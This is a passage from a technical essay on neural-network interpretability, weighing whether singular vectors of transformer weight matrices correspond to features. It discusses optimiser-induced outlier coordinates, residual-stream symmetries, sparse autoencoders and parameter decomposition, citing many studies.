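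The SGD model also learned the least, so it's possible that outliers appear only in better-trained models. *S2D* (2026) cites another comparison with the same outcome, in which kurtosis rose by more than 100 under Adam and stayed far lower under SGD. Slower learning doesn't explain the difference, because the SGD run continued until its loss matched Adam's. This took about 16 times as many steps, which was practical because the model had only 12 million parameters.

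Kaul and colleagues also built an optimiser, OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's averages in randomly rotated coordinates. Combined with a change to the attention softmax, it lowered kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the models worse. The softmax change alone left the outliers in place. This is the best evidence that the outliers come from the axes Adam uses, since OrthoAdam changes nothing else about Adam.

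Muon should have a similar effect. It evens out the singular values of each update, and *Muon-C* (2026) confirms that rotating the rows or columns of the gradient doesn't change the step it takes. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) in models with 1.4 billion parameters. It was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon, but the Muon run still trained the embeddings with Adam, as is usual, and gave each coordinate its own normalisation gain. A run that used Muon for the embeddings too reached 361. Excess kurtosis fell to 0.04 with Adam for the embeddings, a trained matrix to spread out their outliers, and a single normalisation gain. It stayed near zero over a trillion tokens of training.

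This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that the gains don't cause the outliers. Probably several parts of standard training favour the coordinates, and any one of them is enough to produce outliers. Under Adam, removing the gains makes no difference because Adam still favours the same axes. Under Muon, only the gains and the embeddings still favour them. He and colleagues found that removing normalisation layers also greatly reduces outliers, even with a variant of Adam, so the optimiser isn't the only factor. Switching to Muon for fine-tuning has had smaller and less consistent effects. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four benchmarks but slightly higher kurtosis on another.

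Most current models probably have special coordinates to some degree. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) surveyed the optimisers of 28 leading language models, and every publicly disclosed optimiser was a variant of Adam or Muon. Even the models trained with Muon used Adam for their bias terms.

The outliers don't seem to be useful to the model. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the residual stream of a trained model to spread its outliers over all coordinates, so that the numbers are easier to store in 4 bits. The rotation leaves the output unchanged, and the compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 99% of its performance on zero-shot tasks.

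Outlier coordinates could still affect the SVD. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models were those acting on these coordinates, such as the row of an output matrix that writes to one of them. If one row is much larger than the rest, the top output singular vector points nearly along that row's coordinate. *S2D* argues that the dominant singular directions carry meaning and only their extreme singular values are artefacts of the optimiser. This seems too neat, because an oversized row changes the directions as well as the values. Oversized rows may even partly explain why the top singular vectors of GPT-2 are so hard to interpret. Comparing models trained with Adam to models trained with OrthoAdam would test this.

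### What rotating and stretching do to singular vectors

When the stream is rotated, an OV matrix W = UΣVᵀ becomes

RWRᵀ = (RU)Σ(RV)ᵀ.

Rotating the residual stream by R leaves the singular values unchanged and rotates each singular vector along with everything else in the stream. Each vector keeps its angle with every feature. It also keeps its list of tokens, because the unembedding becomes W_U Rᵀ and W_U RᵀRu = W_U u. Singular vectors therefore correspond to the same directions in every rotated version of a model, so the symmetry that makes the stream's coordinates arbitrary is not a reason to reject them.

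A general invertible matrix M, however, turns W into MWM⁻¹, whose singular vectors usually aren't the old ones multiplied by M. This is because v₁ is defined as the input of length one for which W gives the longest output, and M changes the lengths of both inputs and outputs. Singular vectors therefore depend on the choice of inner product, the rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors. The usual choice is the dot product.

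A change of coordinates can make the SVD separate the two mechanisms in the head that handles French and Spanish. The SVD mixed them because their reading directions, b₁ and b₂, are 60 degrees apart. Suppose their writing directions, a₁ and a₂, are orthogonal to each other and to both reading directions. We can then change the coordinates of the plane the head reads from so that a vector x has coordinates b₁ · x and b₂ · x, which puts the reading directions at right angles. We can also stretch the stream along a₁ by a factor of two and have later layers compensate by reading that direction half as strongly. The head's singular values are now 2 and 1, and its singular vectors match the French and Spanish mechanisms exactly.

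Stretching the residual stream along some directions, and adjusting the weights to compensate, can change the input-output pairs that the SVD of a head's weight matrix W returns. Ignoring normalisation, the model still computes the same function. If the head doesn't read its own output and W has rank r, every way of writing W as a sum of r input-output pairs is an SVD for some inner product. The pairs that the SVD returns are therefore special only to the extent that the inner product is.

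### What could justify the ordinary inner product

Normalisation provides one argument that the architecture fixes an inner product on the stream. RMSNorm, which many current models use in place of LayerNorm, divides each stream vector by a multiple of its ordinary length. A rotation leaves that length unchanged, but a stretch generally changes it, and with it the function the model computes. Once the RMSNorm gains are folded into the neighbouring matrices, the only exact symmetries left are rotations, reflections and an overall change of scale. Lengths also determine angles, so fixing them fixes an inner product.

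It isn't a strong constraint, however, because the layers receive only one scaling factor per token from the normalisation. Guda found that the lengths of stream vectors vary very little in the models examined. A stretch that kept these lengths nearly constant would barely affect the model, but could change the singular vectors considerably.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, gives a more informative argument. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Rotations don't change this sum, but stretches do. Among all the stretched versions of a model, the one with the smallest penalty satisfies

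Σ WWᵀ over all writers = Σ WᵀW over all readers.

In this version, the layers write to each direction of the stream as strongly, in total, as they read from it. If they wrote strongly along some direction and read from it weakly, shrinking the stream along that direction would reduce the penalty on the writing weights more than it would increase the penalty on the reading weights. The penalty selects a particular inner product, up to rotation. AdamW, the usual form of Adam with weight decay, doesn't minimise this penalty exactly, so real models may only approach this balance.

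Rotating the stream also leaves the distribution of independent Gaussian starting weights of equal variance unchanged, while stretching it changes the distribution. Similarly, taking a plain gradient descent step and then rotating the stream gives the same weights as rotating first and then taking the step, but this isn't true of stretching. Since so much of training depends on ordinary lengths, it's reasonable to expect its results to show up in ordinary singular vectors, though this doesn't imply that unrelated concepts end up at right angles.

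A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the final stream vector. Multiplying the final stream vector by an invertible matrix M and the unembedding vectors by the inverse transpose of M leaves every score unchanged, so the model's predictions can't determine the angle between two unembedding vectors. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch argue for choosing the inner product by meaning, so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are orthogonal. Under some further assumptions, one can obtain this inner product from the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors.

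Franco and colleagues' first theorem supports the same conclusion. When the residual stream is stretched so that the features are spread evenly, their head's single pair of singular vectors matches the features exactly. Both arguments suggest that an SVD under a different inner product could match a model's concepts better than the ordinary one. Choosing that inner product would require information from outside the weight matrix, about either the vocabulary or the activations. The argument from unembedding vectors applies most directly to the last layer, and the best inner product may differ in earlier layers.

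Guda looks for special directions relative to the unembedding vector of the predicted token. This vector rotates with the residual stream, so it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Guda scrambled the few highest-variance directions orthogonal to it while models were generating text. The output changed at token 1.2 on average, compared with 22.9 for a random 12-dimensional subspace. Scrambling directions of high variance disturbs the stream more, which may explain much of the gap. Ranking directions by variance also relies on the ordinary inner product, as the SVD does.

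### Symmetries inside heads and MLPs

The query-key space inside a head has more freedom than the stream. Attention scores depend only on the product W_QᵀW_K, which stays the same if W_Q becomes NW_Q and W_K becomes N⁻ᵀW_K, for any invertible matrix N. A standard head has no normalisation between the two matrices, so N can stretch as well as rotate. This makes the SVD of W_Q alone unreliable, even for its directions in the stream, because a suitable N can turn any orthonormal basis of W_Q's row space into its right singular vectors. The SVD of the product W_QᵀW_K is the same for every N. The same reasoning applies to W_V, W_O and their product.

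Rotary position encoding reduces this freedom, because N must commute with the rotations that the encoding applies at each position. This leaves only a separate rotation and change of scale for each pair of query coordinates. Weight decay again favours a balance, here W_QW_Qᵀ = W_KW_Kᵀ. In a perfectly balanced head, the SVD of W_Q alone gives the same stream directions as the SVD of the product. Analysing the product is safer, since it doesn't require checking the balance.

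The hidden layer of an MLP has much less freedom, because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. In a ReLU network without biases, the remaining symmetries are reordering the neurons and multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number while dividing its output weights by the same number (McCann, 2026, *Polymorphism Is Rotation*). The neuron-side singular vectors of W_in and W_out are therefore patterns across units that the architecture distinguishes, so one can meaningfully ask whether they are sparse.

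Rescaling neurons, however, can change the singular vectors on the stream side. Suppose one neuron reads the stream along (1, 0) and another along (1, 1)/√2. The top input singular vector of W_in lies halfway between them, 22.5 degrees from each. If we triple the first neuron's input weights and divide its output weights by three, a ReLU network computes the same function, but the top singular vector moves to about 3 degrees from (1, 0). The singular vectors of an MLP matrix therefore depend on how training happened to divide each neuron's scale between its input and output weights, even if one accepts the ordinary inner product. With activation functions smoother than the ReLU, the rescaling no longer preserves the function exactly.

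### What recurs across training runs

Retraining a model from different random starting weights should show which of its directions are more than accidents. McCann compared nine such copies of Pythia-70m, which has 512 stream coordinates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one copy failed on the others, and in most layers its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned two copies. With that rotation, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of the variance.

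The fitted rotations look random by every measure McCann tried. Their average distance from the identity matrix, measured by the root of the summed squared differences, was 31.99, against an expected 32.00 for random rotations. They were also no closer to a reordering of coordinates than random rotations are. This fits the view that the stream's coordinates are arbitrary and that the copies share a geometry that the ordinary inner product describes well.

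But the agreement is weaker for individual features. When McCann ran the same text through two copies, the activations of the same SAE feature were almost uncorrelated before the rotation, and their correlation averaged only 0.25 to 0.44 after it. McCann also reports a result that is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Without any alignment, the output directions of SAEs trained on different copies matched with an average cosine above 0.9. If the streams differed by a random rotation, the best match among some 4,000 directions should have a cosine of only about 0.2. The high value may come from the SAEs themselves, for instance if they all started from the same weights.

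*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds that separately trained models do have similar responses along some individual stream coordinates. It suggests two possible causes. One is Adam, and the other is that some coordinates receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons and so behave like them. The two findings may be compatible, because agreement on a few coordinates would hardly affect measures that average over all 512, particularly if the coordinates were numbered differently in each copy. The fitted rotation is also poorly determined in directions where the activations vary little, so it would tend to look random there.

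The most relevant test for singular vectors would be to align two copies of a model and check whether corresponding heads have the same singular vectors. McCann came closest to this with small two-layer transformers trained to track nested brackets. The models behaved almost identically, and their activations matched well after a rotation. But even after McCann aligned them through every symmetry on the list, some of their weights differed by hundreds of times the threshold set in advance. Some of the mismatch came from heads that hardly affected the output, which training doesn't push towards agreement. If large models are like these small ones, many singular vectors of individual matrices won't recur across copies, even when the features in the residual stream do.

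Wen, Liu and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion with another bracket task in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023). They proved that models with very different attention patterns, including uniform ones, can solve the task equally well. Ordinary training also produced very different solutions, which aren't rotated copies of one another. A single weight matrix may therefore depend on how training happened to distribute the computation across the rest of the network, and no choice of axes can correct for that.

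Other studies report shared subspaces without shared axes. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained small MLPs on modular addition and found that different runs had the same hidden representation up to a rotation. These runs did not match networks trained on another task or on random labels in this way, so the match isn't common to all networks.

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader claim, that models with the same architecture share a weight subspace. Kaushik and colleagues stacked the weights of such models, applied an SVD to the stack, and found that a few directions account for most of the variation between models. Their collection has more than 1,200 models, including 500 sets of low-rank changes to the language model Mistral-7B. Those changes all apply to the same pretrained model,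 so they share its coordinates. That makes a common subspace much less surprising than it would be among models trained from scratch, whose streams may be rotated relative to one another. Kaushik and colleagues also report shared subspaces for some models trained from scratch, which is harder to reconcile with McCann's random rotations, but their theory doesn't cover that case. Even where models do share a subspace, the result doesn't determine which axes to use within it.

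### Making the coordinates meaningful by training

Researchers can also break the symmetry on purpose. In a weight-sparse transformer, training makes most weights exactly zero, so each stream coordinate connects to only a few others. Most rotations would remove these zeros. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (3, 5) loses its only zero under most rotations of its input or output. The zeros therefore make the model's coordinates the natural units of analysis, whatever optimiser trained it.

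*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tested whether weight sparsity makes individual weights easier to understand. It had a language model briefly describe when a given weight matters, then checked the description on new data. The descriptions passed for 17 to 35% of the nonzero weights in two weight-sparse models, compared with 5 to 9% in two ordinary ones. Most weights remained unexplained even in the sparse models, but the gain is large for a method that changes only how the model is trained.

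In such a model, singular vectors could make the weights harder to interpret. The entries of the matrix above show directly that its first input coordinate connects to both outputs and its second to only one. Its input singular vectors mix the two coordinates equally, which hides the missing connection.

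## The view that there are more features than any basis has axes

A weight matrix of rank r has r singular pairs, and rotating them or changing the inner product still gives r pairs. If a model represents thousands of overlapping features in a few hundred dimensions, no set of r axes can give each feature its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that principal component analysis (PCA), factor analysis and independent component analysis (ICA) also return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions.

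### Three features in a plane

Suppose an attention head reads three features whose directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and writes each one back along its own direction. Its OV matrix is

W = d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + d₃d₃ᵀ.

With d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), the sum is 1.5 times the identity matrix. W stretches every direction in the plane by the same amount, so its two singular values are equal and any two perpendicular directions can serve as its singular vectors. Software that computes the SVD will return one such pair, but the choice is arbitrary and depends on the algorithm. W also doesn't determine the number of features, since two orthogonal features of strength 1.5 or five evenly spaced features of strength 0.6 would give the same matrix.

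Rotating the axes can align an axis with at most one of the features. If one axis lies along d₁, the other is 30 degrees from both d₂ and d₃, with d₂ pointing towards one end and d₃ towards the other. A researcher who used vocabulary projection to interpret this second axis would find one concept at each end and might mistake them for opposites.

Making the strengths of two equally strong orthogonal pairs unequal was enough for the SVD to find both, but unequal strengths aren't enough here. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the singular values are 3.87 and 2.13, so W determines the singular vectors well. The top singular vector is 15 degrees from d₁, and the second is 15 degrees from the line of d₃, the weakest feature. The feature of strength 2 is 45 degrees from both, which is as far as a direction in a plane can be from the nearer of two perpendicular axes.

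Whether real models have more features than dimensions is an empirical question. The most familiar evidence is that some neurons respond to several unrelated features, but this can also happen without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and also shows why training might produce a mixed neuron even without superposition. Suppose four features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln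 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features in a model's activations, using a dictionary that can have more directions than the space has dimensions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, pass each activation x through an encoder,

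c = ReLU(Mx + b),

where each row of M is a dictionary direction fᵢ of length one and b is a list of learned biases. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …).

The first term is smaller when the reconstruction is more accurate. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each coefficient, so training produces codes in which most coefficients are zero. Because the directions have a fixed length, the SAE can't reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller coefficients. Bricken and colleagues use separate matrices for the encoder and the dictionary. For a layer of 512 neurons, they trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions.

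An SAE whose dictionary consists of d₁, d₂ and d₃, with no biases, shows how this works. Given d₁ as input, the encoder computes dot products of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the reconstruction is exact. Given d₁ + d₂, the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right features, but the reconstruction is only half as long as the activation. If all three features are equally active, they cancel out and no method could recover them. Like superposition, the SAE works well only when features are rarely active together.

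### Why sparsity can determine a dictionary

Because the three directions add up to zero, adding the same amount to all three coefficients doesn't change the activation. The activation d₁ can be written as (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), or infinitely many other codes. A preference for sparse codes selects (1, 0, 0), since it is the only one with a single nonzero coefficient.

Sparsity can also reveal the features' directions. If the features occur one at a time, the activations lie along three rays, which would be visible in a scatter plot. These are like the radial streaks that Thurstone looked for in test scores, except that three streaks in a plane can't all lie on two perpendicular axes. PCA can't detect the rays because it uses only variances and covariances. If the features are equally common and strong, the variance is the same in every direction of the plane.

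The general condition for a unique code depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) applies to SAEs the classical result that if the spark is greater than 2k, an activation has at most one code with k or fewer nonzero coefficients. If it had two, their difference would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k. The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3, so codes with one active feature are unique. Codes with two may not be, since d₁ + d₂ also equals −d₃, though an SAE's ReLU would exclude that negative code. In 768 dimensions the spark can reach 769 however large the dictionary is, so codes with up to 384 active features can be unique.

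This result takes the dictionary as given. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that the data can also determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions. The dictionary must meet the spark condition, and the samples must combine the features in enough different ways. If each sample combines k of m features, then k × C(m, k)² well-chosen samples are enough, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k features out of m. This comes to 9 samples for three features that occur one at a time, and about 7 × 10⁴⁷ for a thousand features that occur ten at a time. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data, where the recovered dictionary is close to the true one.

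A space can't have more orthogonal directions than dimensions, but a sparse dictionary can have far more, because sparsity limits only how many directions are active together. The theorems showing that sparsity can single out one such dictionary assume that the data are sparse combinations of fixed directions, and they don't show that training a sparse autoencoder will find those directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

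The encoder is another weak point. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual encoder, which is nearly linear, is too simple to compute the codes that the theory covers. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder because they worried that a stronger method might recover features from the activations that the model itself can't access. If that worry is justified, the sparsest code for an activation may not be the one the model uses, even when the theorems' conditions are met.

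### The first comparisons with PCA and ICA

Cunningham and colleagues tested SAEs on the residual streams of small Pythia models. For each direction, a language model wrote a description from samples of text where the direction was active, then used the description to predict the direction's activity on other text. The direction's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. They scored 150 directions per method, using dictionaries with twice as many features as the residual stream has dimensions.

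In early layers, the SAE directions scored far higher than PCA, ICA, random directions and the stream's own coordinates. The advantage shrank with depth: by layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. Individual scores also varied a lot. The first five directions of one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

ICA is the most informative comparison because it has no more axes than PCA but chooses them to make the activity along them non-Gaussian, much as varimax does. Its result in layer 4 suggests that some of the SAE's lead over PCA came from better axes, not only from more of them.

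In another experiment, the model had to complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. Cunningham and colleagues changed that name, then copied either SAE features or PCA components from the altered run into the original one until the model's predictions approached those of the altered run. They needed fewer SAE features than PCA components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity. But the sparser dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately, which limited how close the predictions could get, no matter how many features they copied.

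These experiments compare SAEs with PCA of activations. They don't test the singular vectors of weight matrices or rotated weight directions, though others have scored the rotated directions against SAEs.

### Dictionaries that change with size and seed

Larger dictionaries often split a broad feature into several narrower ones. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a related problem called feature absorption. For example, a direction for words beginning with S can fail to activate on one such word because a separate direction for that word already encodes its first letter.

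The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a word activates two orthogonal features, "begins with S" and the word itself, each with strength 1. Representing them separately adds 2α to the penalty. A single dictionary direction halfway between them reconstructs the activation equally well with a coefficient of √2, which adds only 1.41α. The SAE can therefore lower the penalty by learning a direction that mixes the two features. Its "begins with S" direction then doesn't activate on this word, an exception that may not exist in the model.

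Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs don't find canonical units. They trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and found that many of these directions were combinations. The one for Einstein, for example, broke down into scientist, Germany and famous person. In the same year, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and obtained directions whose automatic interpretability scores were similar to those from trained models. A good score therefore doesn't show that a direction reflects something the model has learned. Some of the structure may come from the text itself and persist through a random network.

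Dictionaries also depend on their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 directions on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were common to the runs. SAEs with the penalty described above shared more features across runs than those that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of the features a model uses. In response to such results, *Position* (2025) argues that the field should prioritize consistency between runs.

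The 30% figure makes the disagreement look more damaging than it is. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that the features that recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms. In a synthetic model, some true features occupied a small subspace instead of a single line. Different runs recovered the same subspace but divided it into different directions, so the rotation problem also occurs in a dictionary with more directions than dimensions.

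A learned dictionary is therefore also a choice. It depends on its size, penalty, encoder and seed, so in this respect it is less constrained than an SVD basis, whose vectors are normally unique up to sign. But the same is true of a random matrix's singular vectors, so uniqueness is little evidence that the vectors are features. An advantage of the dictionary is that its main assumption can visibly fail. If activations aren't sparse combinations of a moderate number of directions, the SAE will need many active directions or reconstruct badly. Every matrix has an SVD, so computing one provides no such check. Good reconstruction still doesn't prove that the dictionary has found the model's features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a wider dictionary supplies more candidates without establishing that they are the model's features.

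### Splitting weights into parts that need not be orthogonal

Parameter decomposition analyses the weights without requiring orthogonal components. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into components that should add up to the original weights. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be simple, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers. The method encourages simplicity by penalising the components' singular values, which pushes each component towards low rank. It therefore uses singular values to measure complexity, but doesn't take the components' directions from the SVD of the original weight matrices.

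Each of these components was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, as the SVD does. But the u vectors need not be orthogonal to each other, nor do the v vectors, and there can be more parts than the rank of the matrix.

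For each input, small auxiliary networks estimate how important each part is on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the network's output. Another penalty pushes the importances towards 0. A part therefore counts as unimportant for an input only if the network gives about the same output whether that part is kept, removed or scaled down.

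This objective favours features over singular vectors when features are sparse. In the superposition toy model with 40 features in ten dimensions, an input with one active feature needs only the part for that feature. The same input generally has a component along each of the ten input singular vectors, so a decomposition into singular pairs would need all ten pairs.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy models that included the following matrices:

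| Matrix | Singular pairs, at most | Parts found |
|---|---|---|
| compresses 5 features into 2 dimensions | 2 | 5 |
| compresses 40 features into 10 dimensions | 10 | 40 |
| identity matrix in 2 dimensions | 2 | 2 |
| input matrix of 50 neurons that compute 100 functions | 50 | 100 |
| output matrix of the same neurons | 50 | 50, acting together |

In the first two rows, the parts matched the true directions with an average cosine of 1.000, regardless of the random seed. The SVD can't recover these directions. If the five features form a regular pentagon, the two singular values are equal, so the singular vectors that lie in the plane are arbitrary.

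The output matrix in the last row is a harder case because nobody was sure of the right answer beforehand. The earlier method of Braun and colleagues split it into 100 parts, one per function. Bushnaq and colleagues think this split was a mistake caused by a badly chosen setting, and that the whole matrix is one mechanism with rank 50. Its 50 parts are always active together, so they "need not align with any particular basis". For a mechanism like this, there is only a subspace to find, and singular vectors would describe it as well as any other axes.

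### Decomposing a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then applied a stricter version to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Training still uses random multipliers, but it also searches for the combination of multipliers that does the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method to an SVD, except that it allows more parts than the rank and groups weights by their downstream effects, after the nonlinear functions have acted.

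The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, and an average token needed 205 of them. Many had a recognisable role. In one attention layer, for example, a query part responds to forms of "to be", and a key part responds to "it". But the description is incomplete. Running the model with only the parts marked as important raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute. A longer search could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts that wrecked the output.

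The method avoids feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). They also tested transcoders, SAE-like networks that imitate MLP layers, and these used more directions when more were available. The difference comes from the requirement that unimportant parts can be on or off. If a decomposition split one mechanism into many specialised copies, switching on the unused copies would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

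Parameter decomposition does less well on stability across seeds. Directions from one run had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with their closest matches in another, compared with 0.13 for untrained parts and 0.81 for transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" instead of one correct set. If so, parameter decomposition also involves choosing among possible sets.

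Narrower targets give more consistent results. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed the same model, targeting only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs gave closely matching results, particularly for the input directions. The method also needs ordinary text in the background, because the two prompts alone leave the parts arbitrary in any direction the prompts don't use.

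In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the output directions of two pairs of parts and rescaled them. The edited model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", while its predictions on other text hardly changed. This is good evidence that the parts carry out the computation, because training never optimised them for swapping. However, the test used short memorised phrases, which are an easy case.

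It isn't clear that full decomposition works in larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the adversarial method to single matrices of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model was then given five passages, four on which one part was active and one on which another part was active, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 20% and 22% of the time, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

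Cao and colleagues argue that weights alone can't determine which decomposition a model uses, so their method learns weight parts and activation features together. It scored 62% and 57% on the same test. But the parts only have to reproduce the original matrix's output on real text, not add up to the matrix itself, so the method is closer to a transcoder than to a decomposition of the weights. Cao and colleagues also call earlier work with SVD limited in interpretability, but they didn't include singular vectors in the comparison.

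### Whether one matrix needs more axes than it has

Those who favour singular vectors can reply that even if a model has more features than dimensions, no single matrix uses them all. An attention head that responds to a few dozen features has enough singular pairs for each feature to have its own. In the toy models of Franco and colleagues, the strongest features each had their own pair.

The decomposed language model gives this reply some support. In its second attention layer, the query matrix uses only 15 parts, the key matrix 48, the value matrix 226 and the output matrix 97. Each of these matrices is 768 by 768, so it can have up to 768 singular pairs. The layer's two MLP matrices use another 462 parts between them, for a total of 848, so none of the six matrices uses more parts than the number of singular pairs it can have. This is the sparsest layer, but the whole model's 9,972 parts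 are also well below the 18,432 singular pairs that its matrices could have.

These counts may be too low. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that some parts combine two unrelated computations, one for inputs along the part's input direction and another for inputs in the opposite direction. The model is also small, and a larger one may put more features into each matrix. Still, the rank limit doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in this model.

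Having enough axes doesn't make them the right ones, however. The parts need not be orthogonal, and the SVD also insists on pairing each input direction with exactly one output direction. The query part for "to be" interacts with two key parts, the one for "it" and another for words such as "there" that often come before the verb. If q is the query direction and k₁ and k₂ are the key directions, the two interactions contribute

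αqk₁ᵀ + βqk₂ᵀ = q(αk₁ + βk₂)ᵀ

to the QK matrix. This has rank one, so on its own it has a single pair of singular vectors, and the key direction in that pair is a mixture. If k₁ and k₂ are orthogonal and the interactions are equally strong, the mixture has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The SVD merges the two even though there is plenty of room to keep them apart.

Computing the SVD head by head is also a problem when a mechanism spans multiple heads. Every query and key part in this layer is spread over more than one head. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the interaction between one query part and one key part, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had attended strongly to them. An SVD of each head's QK matrix would describe that one mechanism separately in each head, mixed with whatever else the head does.

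## Whether another basis does as well

Even if a weight matrix has enough singular pairs for all the features it uses, its singular vectors may still mix those features. Researchers can test this by using other axes of the same space for the same task and comparing the results. No other axes should do better if the singular vectors are the concepts the model uses, but a well-chosen rotation should do better if they are like unrotated factors in factor analysis.

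### What each control can show

The value of a comparison depends on how much the other axes share with the singular vectors:

| Control | What it keeps | What it rules out if the singular vectors do better |
|---|---|---|
| random matrix | size | the reader or the measure finds structure in anything |
| singular vectors rotated at random through the whole stream | size, rank and singular values | the singular values alone produce the result |
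| singular vectors rotated at random within the space they span | all of these and the subspace | any axes of that subspace would do |
| rotation chosen by a rule such as varimax | all of these and the subspace | this rule finds better axes |

Millidge and Black's Gaussian matrices are a control of the first kind, so they don't show whether other axes of a trained matrix are just as readable.

Random rotations are a weak baseline. In the space spanned by a head's 64 singular vectors, a random axis typically has a cosine of about 0.125 with each of them, so its token list blends all 64. Axes that each mix only two concepts, like the singular vectors of the French and Spanish head, would look far better. Beating random rotations therefore shows that singular vectors are better than average axes, but another basis could still do better.

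A basis chosen by a rule is a stronger baseline, but the comparison is unfair if it uses the score that the rule maximises. Varimax, for example, looks for the rotation with the largest sum of fourth powers, so the singular vectors can at best tie with it on that sum. A fair comparison needs a measure that neither basis was chosen to maximise, such as whether a rater can find the theme of a list of words without knowing where the list came from.

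### Splitting a head's attention over singular pairs

Franco and colleagues used random rotations to test a prediction of their theory that they call sparse attention decomposition. A head with QK matrix Ω gives a query token r and a key token s the score

ℓ(r, s) = rᵀΩs = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · r)(vₖ · s).

Suppose r is a sum of feature directions wᵢ with strengths fᵢ, and s is a sum of the same directions with strengths gⱼ. The term for pair k is then

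σₖ Σᵢⱼ fᵢ (wᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · wⱼ) gⱼ.

If the features the head uses lie along its singular vectors, this term is large only when r contains the feature along uₖ and s contains the one along vₖ. A token pair with few such features should therefore produce few large terms.

Since the softmax responds only to differences between scores, Franco and colleagues split up the relative attention. For key j among m keys, this is

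ℓ̃ⱼ = ℓⱼ − (average of the other m − 1 scores).

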